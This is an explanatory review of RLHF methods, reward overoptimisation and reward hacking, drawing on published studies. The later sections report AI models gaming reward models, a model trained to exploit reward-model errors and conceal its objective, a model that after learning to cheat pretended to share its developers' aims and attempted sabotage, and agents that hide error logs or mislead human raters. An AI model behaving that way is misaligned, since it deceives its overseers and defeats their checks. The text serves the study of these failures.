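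DPO and PPO can still produce different models. In one test, Rafailov and colleagues trained models to write positive film reviews, with an automatic classifier supplying the true reward. For any given KL divergence, DPO earned more reward than PPO, even when PPO had access to the classifier. Both methods optimise the same objective, so PPO must have failed to reach the optimum. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to a human-written summary about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. People comparing the two directly chose DPO 58% of the time. The largest model in these tests had only 6 billion parameters.

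DPO learns only from the pairs in its dataset, while PPO can get a score for any new response the policy generates. Liu and colleagues conclude that a separate reward model can be better when comparisons are scarce or the assumptions about preferences are wrong. DPO is most attractive when the policy is flexible enough to represent the preferences well.

### Choosing the best of several

Best-of-N leaves the language model unchanged. The model generates N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. If each response has a 20% chance of being the better answer about the sky, the chance of getting that answer at least once is 36% with two responses and 67% with five. Best-of-5 therefore has about the same effect in this example as training at β = 0.5.

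Gui and colleagues show that the resemblance is general, because both methods reweight the reference model's responses in favour of higher rewards. When many different responses are possible and the scores have no ties, a best-of-N response beats one sampled ordinarily from the reference model with probability N / (N + 1), and the KL divergence from that model is log N − (N − 1) / N. The win rate is 80% at a divergence of 0.64 for N = 4, and 94% at 1.84 for N = 16. No policy with the same divergence could have a win rate more than 1 percentage point higher.

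*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the divergence formula gives an upper limit and that the true divergence can be much lower. For example, if a model has only two possible responses, both equally likely, the divergence can never exceed log 2 (about 0.69), however many samples it draws.

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. If the reward model gives the top response 100 instead of 3, best-of-N makes the same choice, while the exponential formula would put nearly all the probability on that response. Best-of-N is therefore less vulnerable to errors in the spacing of scores, but equally vulnerable to a bad response that gets the top score. It also requires generating N responses for every answer. To avoid this, Gui and colleagues trained a model to imitate best-of-N output. Copying the winning responses alone helped only marginally, so they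 also trained it on the contrast between the best and worst responses in each batch.

### One bias, three algorithms

All three methods favour the answers that raters prefer. Suppose 73% of raters prefer the mistaken explanation that the sky reflects the oceans, and the model initially gives that explanation 20% of the time. A reward model that accurately fits these preferences scores it 1 point higher. If PPO reaches the solution at β = 0.5, the model gives the mistaken explanation 65% of the time. DPO has the same 65% target but doesn't calculate a separate score, and best-of-5 gives 67%. Switching algorithms can change the computation required, the stability and how far the policy moves, but it adds no information that the raters were wrong.

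Training can also amplify a majority preference. If the reference model gives two answers equally often and 73% of raters prefer one of them, the solution at β = 0.5 produces that answer 88% of the time. The same arithmetic applies whether raters prefer an answer because it is clearer or because it agrees with the user.

The choice of algorithm has more influence on side effects that raters didn't ask for. When Gui and colleagues trained models on a dialogue dataset, best-of-N and their method for imitating it achieved high win rates while changing response length less than other methods did. Some biases also come from the reward model, which can exaggerate a tendency in the data. Stiennon and colleagues had raters make small edits that improved summaries. When the edit also made the summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model did so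 only 62.6% of the time. Better modelling might fix that difference, but it would not change a preference for long answers that the raters really held.

### What the method achieved in 2020 and 2022

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI produced the first convincing results on a demanding language task by training models to summarise Reddit posts. They collected 64,832 comparisons and measured how often people preferred a model's summary to the one written by the post's author. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on feedback won 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate human summaries.

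Length accounted for part of the improvement, because the feedback models had learned to write longer summaries. After the researchers corrected for this, people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time, down by about 5 points. Although the same model had trained only on Reddit posts, it summarized news articles almost as well as a model trained on news.

Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of raters' time, and the researchers lacked the resources to spend a similar amount on high-quality example summaries, which left an important gap in the experiment. The results show that feedback improved on imitating the existing Reddit summaries, but not that comparing summaries was a better use of the raters' hours than writing new ones would have been.

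InstructGPT extended the method from one task to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for imitation, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO. Raters preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good behaviour. Many of the test prompts came from people using earlier InstructGPT models, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3.

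Those figures cover the whole training process. InstructGPT's 73% win rate over a model of the same size that had only imitated example answers is a better measure of what the comparisons added. Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

PPO on its own made the model worse at several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Raising β reduced the reward and never fully restored the lost performance. Mixing in some of the original text-prediction training worked better, though a gap remained on some tests. The finished model still made odd mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several possible reasons. It also said that nobody could accurately predict what would happen to a pumpkin hit by a cannonball. The researchers suspected that this excessive caution came partly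 from their instructions to raters to reward answers that acknowledged uncertainty.

### Where human comparisons stand now

Many recent models still train on comparisons, but often no person makes them. Melikidze and colleagues list Zephyr, Tülu 3 and Olmo 2 among the open models trained on responses that an LLM judge had scored or ranked. Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 trained on pairs made without a judge, in which a large model's response was assumed to be better than a small one's. The Bradley–Terry formula can be applied to all of this data, but its probabilities then reflect a judge model's ratings or a rule of thumb rather than the choices of a group of people.

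Verifiable rewards come from a program that checks a mathematical answer or a piece of code, so they remove the comparison as well. The rest of the training can stay the same. If a correct answer earns 1, an incorrect one earns 0, and the model is right 20% of the time, the KL-penalised solution at β = 1 again raises the figure to 40%. Raters' tastes can't distort this reward, though a badly written test can. Liu and colleagues treat the method as an extension of RLHF, but such checks can't score most explanations, advice or creative writing.

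Rubric grading handles some of the remaining cases. A language model grades responses against a written list of what they should contain, much as judge models apply written principles. Rafailov and colleagues already called the principles in Constitutional AI a rubric in 2023. A rubric for the question about the sky could require the answer to mention scattering, so the ocean explanation would score poorly even if most raters liked it. This would help only if the rubric's writer knew the right answer and thought to include it.

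Human comparisons have therefore gone from being the main source of the reward to one of several, at least in open models with published training recipes. Those recipes don't show how many comparisons companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still buy from raters for their own assistants. People's choices also still matter in testing finished models. Liu and colleagues point out that public "arenas", which rank models by asking people which of two answers is better, use the same paired comparisons as reward modelling. Developers who train without human raters may therefore still be trying to build models that people prefer.

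## Scoring well on the reward model without being better

PPO and best-of-N both search for responses that the reward model scores highly, and some of those responses are bad in ways that any rater would notice. For example, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) asked a language model what is full of holes but still holds water, and selected the answer that a small reward model scored highest. Out of 10 answers, this was "A sponge", but out of 100 it was an answer about a tornado whose winds are full of sharp debris, which scored nearly four times as high.

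Reward hacking means earning a high proxy reward in a way that its designers did not want. Overoptimisation is the stage of training when the proxy reward still rises but true quality falls. One can happen without the other. For example, a policy that pads its answers to gain points is hacking the reward, but the overall quality of its answers may still be rising if they are also becoming more accurate.

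### A definition that almost every proxy fails

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines reward hacking. A proxy reward and a true reward are "hackable" if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns 1 proxy point and cleaning the other two rooms earns none. The owner would rather have the two rooms clean, so this proxy is hackable. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, it never scores a cleaning plan above one the owner would prefer.

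That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic earns more proxy reward than one that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times out of ten (1 against 0.9), but it is worth less to the owner (1 against 1.9). Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all policies that can choose at random, as language models do, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant.

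Under this definition, a proxy is hackable if some improvement on it could lower the true reward, even if training would never find that improvement. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this is conservative. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a looser test from Laidlaw and colleagues, which applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under the starting policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse than the starting policy. A proxy can pass this test even if training loses some of the quality it gained earlier.

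### Where the errors come from

Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, of his course on RLHF, summarises a 2023 talk in which John Schulman separated three sources of error:

- Approximation error arises when the reward model can't represent what people prefer, however much data it has. A single score per response can't reproduce preferences that run in a circle, for instance.
- Estimation error arises because the reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons and fits accidents in them.
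- Optimisation error arises when the policy trains too hard against the reward model.

More comparisons reduce estimation error but do little to correct a reward model of the wrong form. Stopping training earlier limits the damage from all three sources, but it also gives up any real improvement that further training would have brought.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, show that reward models trained on the same comparisons can be about equally accurate and still disagree about which output is best. They trained 25 reward models on the same comparisons of Reddit summaries, changing only the random seeds. The largest models in this set averaged 71.4% accuracy on new pairs, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet two of them with different pretraining seeds chose different winners from the same 16 summaries more than half the time. A developer could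 not have used accuracy on ordinary pairs to decide which one to trust.

Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting. An overoptimised policy scores higher even on new prompts, but its score no longer tracks what users want.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Measuring overoptimisation with people would take an enormous number of judgements, because they would have to rate the policy's output again at every stage of training. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and optimised a policy against each proxy. They could then score the policy's output with the gold model at every stage.

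The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the gold score R as a function of d = √KL, the square root of the policy's divergence from its starting point, with R set to 0 at the start. With their coefficients renamed, the fitted curves are:

best-of-N: R(d) = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (a − c × log d)

The coefficient a, which differs between the formulas, describes how quickly optimisation improves results, while b and c describe how quickly that benefit declines.

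The best-of-N curve has a slope of a − 2bd, so the gold score peaks at a² / (4b) when d = a / (2b). By d = a / b, the entire gain is lost. The table shows these results for invented values, a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| Distance d | KL divergence | Number of samples N | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | **1.00** |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0.00 |

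Halving b would move the best-of-N peak from d = 2 to d = 4 and double its height. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/c − 1) and falls back to zero gain at about 2.7 times that distance, while the best-of-N curve does so at twice its peak distance. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data with up to 1,000 samples and then tested it with up to 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach a similar result, so a given divergence doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

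With larger reward models, the gold score peaked higher and at a greater divergence. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a hardly changed with the reward model's size, while c fell steadily. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't change the gold score, but training on four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially. A larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from training, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence.

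Random error alone does not explain the fall. If the proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise follow bell curves of the same width, then half of any gain in the proxy score is real and true quality never goes down. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

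The gold model was an imperfect stand-in for people. Among the sample answers published for the riddle about holes, it gave the highest score to one about potholes that let water damage passing vehicles, slightly above "A sponge". The experiment measures only how far a proxy departs from the gold model that labelled its data, so it cannot show what happens when raters' choices depart from what people want.

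### What later measurements added

The same pattern at least begins to appear when the comparisons come from humans. Eisenstein and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers at Anthropic split a set of human comparisons in two and trained a separate reward model on each part. The researchers then trained a policy against one reward model and used the other only to measure the policy. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point.

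Methods without a separate reward model also overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. The curve's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic in KL divergence. This suggests the problem comes from optimising hard against a limited set of comparisons, whether or not the developer first trains a reward model on them.

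Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy could produce. The peak gain grew roughly in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%.

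The rule comes from a simple model in which the quality of responses follows a bell curve. The best of m responses is then expected to be better than the average by roughly √(2 log m) standard deviations, and comparisons can only help to pick out responses that they cover. Optimising up to a KL divergence of K can raise quality by at most √(2K) standard deviations. The smaller of the two limits applies, so the sensible divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In this model, doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 more units of KL divergence.

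√log M fitted the results better than log M for the larger proxies, but the two fitted about equally well for the smallest, which had 0.6 billion parameters. The trend also persisted when the researchers added enough noise to change a third of the labels. But Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy, and they didn't use human raters.

### What reward models get wrong

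Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five open reward models, four of them at or near the top of a standard benchmark. To study length, they compared incorrect answers to school mathematics questions with correct answers that were either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). Padding should not affect which answer is right.

The oldest reward model usually picked the correct answer when it was padded, but did no better than chance when it was concise. Developers of several newer models had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and these models sometimes made the opposite mistake, scoring a short wrong answer above a long correct one. On a broader set of responses, the correlation between length and score was 0.61 for the oldest model and 0.27 for one of the newest. The mathematics test is more informative than these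 correlations, which don't prove bias because longer responses can be better.

Confident wording also raises scores. When Fein and colleagues added an expression of uncertainty to correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Changing the order of options in a question shifted results by 2% to 28%. Scores also varied with how closely a response resembled the writing of particular language models. This effect was small on average, but for some pairings of reward model and writing style it accounted for 4% to 16% of the variation in how responses ranked.

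The effect of formatting is harder to measure. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text among the features that reward models exploit. Xu and colleagues' reward model did badly on RM-Bench, but that benchmark doesn't separate formatting from other aspects of style.

Some of these tendencies may come from the raters, who often prefer longer answers. To isolate the reward model's own errors, *BiasReducer* (2026) uses 1,000 pairs in which people chose the shorter response and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much formatting. A reward model that picks the longer response in such a pair is wrong by the raters' own standard.

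Fein and colleagues also tried a simple repair. They compared a reward model's internal activity on padded and concise answers, took the average difference as a "direction" that represents length, and removed it before the model calculated its score. In the oldest reward model, this cut the correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on the general benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the repaired models chose the best of 64 answers to mathematics questions, accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so removing the bias made little difference to the answers selected. The same kind of repair did not work for agreement with the user or for sensitivity to writing style.

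*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when several superficial features each carry some information about quality, training can still exploit the others after one is suppressed. For example, a policy that is no longer rewarded for length may raise its score by sounding confident. The paper also cites two methods for correcting length bias that lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer response.

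### A model taught what reward models like

A policy usually finds a reward model's errors by trial and error, but a language model could also read about them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested what a model might do with such knowledge. They invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate and marking down advice to see a doctor. They then trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up articles, memos and abstracts that described these errors as real.

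The documents hardly changed the model's behaviour. Next, the researchers trained it to exploit 47 of the errors, using example responses and then reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that had those 47 faults. They held out the other 5 by removing examples where any of them could have applied and by ensuring that exploiting them did not affect the simulated reward. The trained model exploited the 47 errors, as expected, but also exploited the 5 held-out errors substantially more often than before.

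In another test, the researchers put several news articles in the prompt, one of which said that reward models give high scores to code blocks. When they asked about a different article, on solar panels, the model put its answer in a code block. This fits better with a general tendency to do whatever the model has read will score highly with reward models than with 47 separately trained habits.

This experiment shows that such a tendency can form, but not that ordinary RLHF produces it. The researchers supplied the false information, rewarded its use and trained the model not to reveal its objective, because they wanted a test case for auditors. Of the four teams that investigated the model, the three with access to its training data worked out what it was doing, while the team without access failed.

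### Programs as graders

A program that computes the reward can also reward the wrong behaviour. Skalse and colleagues mention a boat in a racing game that circled to collect bonuses instead of following the course, and Lambert describes current models that exploit test programs and tools instead of solving the task. More comparisons would not help here, because the developer has to repair the program. Such hacking can also affect behaviour outside the task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it on programming tasks from the company's production training. After the model learned to cheat, it also cooperated with malicious requests, pretended to share its developers' aims and attempted sabotage, without being trained to do so. RLHF on ordinary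 chat prompts restored good behaviour in chat but not in tasks where the model acted with tools. The researchers counteracted the spread by preventing the cheating, by using more varied safety training, or by telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable. Because they supplied the information about cheating, the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen without it.

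### Limits of the KL penalty

The KL penalty is the standard defence, and it works partly by making the policy stop sooner, which helps when training would otherwise go too far. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the size of the penalty. A penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, much as ending training early would have, but the policy was no better at that distance than one trained without it. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) increased the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 0.1, which lowered the proxy reward but made a judge model prefer the policy's answers more often.

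Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values become rarer so slowly that no exponential curve can keep up with them. Suppose the chance that a random response has an error of size t is about 1/t². A policy can raise its average reward by 10 points in either of these ways:

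- It can produce responses with an error of 1,000 one time in 100 instead of one time in a million. The KL divergence is about 0.08.
- It can produce responses with an error of a million one time in 100,000 instead of one time in a trillion. The KL divergence is about 0.00015.

The larger the error, the less KL divergence a policy needs for the same gain in average reward. A policy can therefore earn an enormous average reward with almost no KL divergence, while the quality of nearly all its responses stays the same. If errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty in theory raises true quality without limit, provided quality itself has no upper limit.

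Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strange inputs with very high scores. Producing the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, a very small gain for that much divergence. The theorem also proves that bad policies exist without showing that training would reach them. But the reassuring half of the theory assumes that errors are independent of quality, which the researchers think is probably false in practice. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

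### Bounded rewards and several reward models

Bounding the reward limits how much a model can gain by raising its score. Fu and colleagues compare each response's score r with the score r_ref of a reference response to the same prompt, and train on σ(r − r_ref). Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this is the probability that raters would prefer the new response. It rises quickly when the two scores are close and levels off as it approaches 1, so once a response clearly beats the reference, raising its score further adds almost nothing to the reward.

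They compared this with other defences by using PPO to train a model with 2 billion parameters. The win rate in the table is how often another language model, acting as judge, preferred the model's answers after PPO to its answers before, corrected for length. MT-Bench is a separate test of conversation.

| Reward used in PPO | Win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
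| Unmodified reward | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Reward cut off near its running average | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Reward model with length separated out | 0.0% | 1.36 |
| Several reward models averaged into one | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Reward rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Probability of beating the reference | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Training on the unmodified reward made the model much worse. These results come from the end of one pass through the data, so they don't necessarily reflect the best version of the model reached during training. Cutting off extreme scores didn't help in this test, perhaps because the limits rose with the average. Bounded rewards seem to help partly by stabilising PPO's value function, since their advantage was smaller with an algorithm that doesn't use one.

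Bounding also leaves the order of the scores unchanged. If the answer about the tornado outscores "A sponge" before the transformation, it still does afterwards, and best-of-N would still select it. Correcting the order requires different information, such as a second opinion.

An ensemble combines several reward models in the hope that they make different mistakes. One method takes the average of their scores and subtracts the standard deviation. If three reward models score one response 3, 0 and 0, and another 1, 1 and 1, both responses average 1. Subtracting the standard deviation lowers the first to about −0.4 and leaves the second at 1, so a policy gains little from a response that only one model overrates.

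Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when each member was pretrained separately. Members that shared pretraining tended to overrate the same responses. But even the more varied ensembles shared errors, because their members had all learned from the same comparisons. Policies trained against them still wrote summaries that were too long when the goal was quality and too short when the goal was factual accuracy, and assistants overused stock answer formats.

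### Asking again

New comparisons can correct errors that every member of an ensemble shares, because raters see what the policy now produces. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit of training a new reward model at regular intervals. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the predicted gold score is c × d × log k higher than with one round. Under the same assumptions, the highest achievable score is k times as high.

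That prediction is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that every round starts afresh with the same coefficients. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail once the rounds become short enough, but they did not test it. The direct evidence comes from the Pong and Gemma experiments, in which asking for comparisons throughout training worked better than collecting them all in advance.

Aouad and colleagues measured slow √log M growth, but their comparisons all came from one fixed model, so this result doesn't settle the matter either. A few hundred comparisons of the strange responses a policy has recently learned to produce may be more useful than thousands of comparisons of ordinary ones. This depends on raters recognising the strange responses as bad, which is easy with a tornado that supposedly holds water and much harder with a wrong answer that reads well.

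## Answers that persuade the person judging them

In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind used human comparisons to train a simulated robot to grasp objects. The robot instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to raters watching from the camera's angle. OpenAI dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth.

The reward model may have predicted the raters' preferences correctly, since they did prefer clips that looked like grasping, so the developers had to change what the raters could see.

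A language model can produce the same kind of result in text. A rater may prefer a wrong answer because it sounds confident, quotes evidence the rater has no time to check, or leaves out the step containing the error.

### Confident wording and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether tone affects how many errors people notice. The researchers gave several language models a hidden instruction to answer either with authority or with caution and uncertainty, and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors in the responses. They then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true rate.

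Crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall, especially in assertive responses. They also thought the cautious responses contained more errors than the ordinary responses, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Other crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the responses, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the responses seemed. The correlation doesn't show which caused which, since a good answer may seem assertive because it is good. But an earlier part of the study suggests that general impressions affect judgements of fact. When Hosking and colleagues paired some responses with the wrong prompt, which made them irrelevant but no less true, crowdworkers still marked them down for factual errors. In the same part of the study, a factual error lowered the overall score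 much less than a refusal to answer did.

If raters reward confidence, a reward model that scores hedged answers lower may be predicting their judgments accurately. It is less clear from this study whether training then makes models more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same level of rated quality, but the two models differ in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

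### Training against fallible judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people could judge a model's output before and after RLHF, using two tasks with checkable answers.

In the first task, the model received a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on this task using PPO. They tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public arena for ranking models.

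In the second task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote Python programs to solve difficult problems. There weren't enough human judgements of such programs to train a reward model, so the researchers first watched how people checked them. People usually wrote two or three simple tests. The researchers therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average.

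This simple reward predicted people's verdicts nearly as well as another person's verdicts did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63. Actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with people's verdicts, so the reward predicted what people would approve better than correctness did.

The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge the output of both versions of each model, without telling them which version had produced it. The readers had the passage and 3 minutes for each question. The students had 10 minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

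| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

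True accuracy barely improved in any of these settings, so most of the extra approval went to wrong answers. The last column covers only problems that both versions got wrong, about 100 in each setting. With the task-specific reward model, readers judged the trained model's answers less accurately than chance.

Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes when judging the model's answers after RLHF than before. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because the readers used their full 3 minutes for both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

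The evaluators' comments help explain their mistakes. Both versions of the question-answering model made up evidence, but the untrained version's evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and its arguments could switch from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained version stuck to one answer. In one case it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing.

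The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on tests instead of reading the code. For one problem, an evaluator would have preferred the trained model's program because it passed all the tests the evaluator wrote, even though it passed only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

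Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Accuracy improved, and the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose much less. Since the training algorithm was the same, this suggests that the flawed reward caused the larger increase.

### How far the result reaches

The passages were about 5,000 tokens long (a little under 4,000 words), and most people would need about 15 minutes to read one. Readers with 3 minutes could look for a few key sentences but could not check an argument against the whole text. The experiment therefore measures how persuasive the answers were to people who couldn't fully verify them. Many real raters are in that position, but Wen and colleagues did not test whether the effect would shrink with more time or more capable evaluators.

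A more serious objection concerns the training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the question-answering reward models were never given the passage. They scored each argument using only the question and the two possible answers, so they could not check whether it was true to the text.

The model in training had too little information as well. The code cut off each passage after fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as no longer containing enough information to settle the question. The model's accuracy was about 52% before training and 50% after, roughly what guessing between two options would achieve. When they reran the original code, the model ended up giving the same letter, either A or B,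 about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the training with the general reward model and gave both models the full passage. This required a newer language model, Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and they also had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the proxy reward rose with it. To isolate the effect of the missing text, they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the passages again. Accuracy then stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. The missing text explains why the model didn't learn to answer correctly, but some of the original result must have come from the older model or its prompts.

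Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was deliberate, because human judges often can't see everything either. That is reasonable to study, but their paper describes the set-up as a standard RLHF pipeline and doesn't mention that the reward models lacked the passage. A developer training a model to answer questions about a text would normally let it read the text.

The critique has gaps too. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so they didn't measure whether people would accept more wrong answers from the repaired model. They also didn't retrain with the task-specific reward model or on the programming task. For the programming task, they found that the original code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. The programming result comes from only ten evaluators and has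 weak statistical support (p = 0.049).

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. Real people accepted more wrong answers from these models after training, so training on a reward that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones can teach a model to be persuasive. The rerun suggests that answering correctly is an effective way to earn the reward when the model can find the right answer and the reward model can identify it. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they dispute how much this experiment shows about the size of the effect in ordinary RLHF.

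### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters' limited information becomes a bigger problem when a model acts as well as writes. When an assistant searches the web or runs commands on a computer, the rater may see only a log or a final report. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF rewards in this situation, which they call partial observability.

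One analysis of RLHF assumes that raters form a belief about what happened from what they can see, then compare outputs by how good they expect them to be. RLHF then trains the policy to maximise this apparent value, which may differ from the true value.

In one of their examples, an agent installs a graphics driver, which earns 1 point, and may then try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs the driver. Success earns another 10 points and failure loses 5. The agent can also hide any error message by adding code to the command. The user dislikes this, so a hidden failure loses 1 point more than a visible one.

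A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the driver. Suppose a rater who sees this log thinks the two explanations are equally likely. Stopping is worth 1 point and a hidden failure is worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5, so the rater values the log at their average, −2. A visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding the error therefore makes a failure look 2 points better to the rater, although it is 1 point worse.

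The table gives the average value of each strategy in two cases. In the first, the installation succeeds 50% of the time and the rater thinks a silent log has a 50% chance of hiding a failure. In the second, these figures are 10% and 90%. The highest value in each column is in bold.

| Strategy | Case 1: true value | Case 1: apparent value | Case 2: true value | Case 2: apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
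| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | **1.0** | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, show errors | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the agent should attempt the installation and show any errors, but RLHF trains it to hide them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the trained policy looks better to raters than the best policy does and leads them to overestimate its results more. Here the average overestimate is 1.5 points. Showing errors would look better to the rater only if they were more than 83% sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure.

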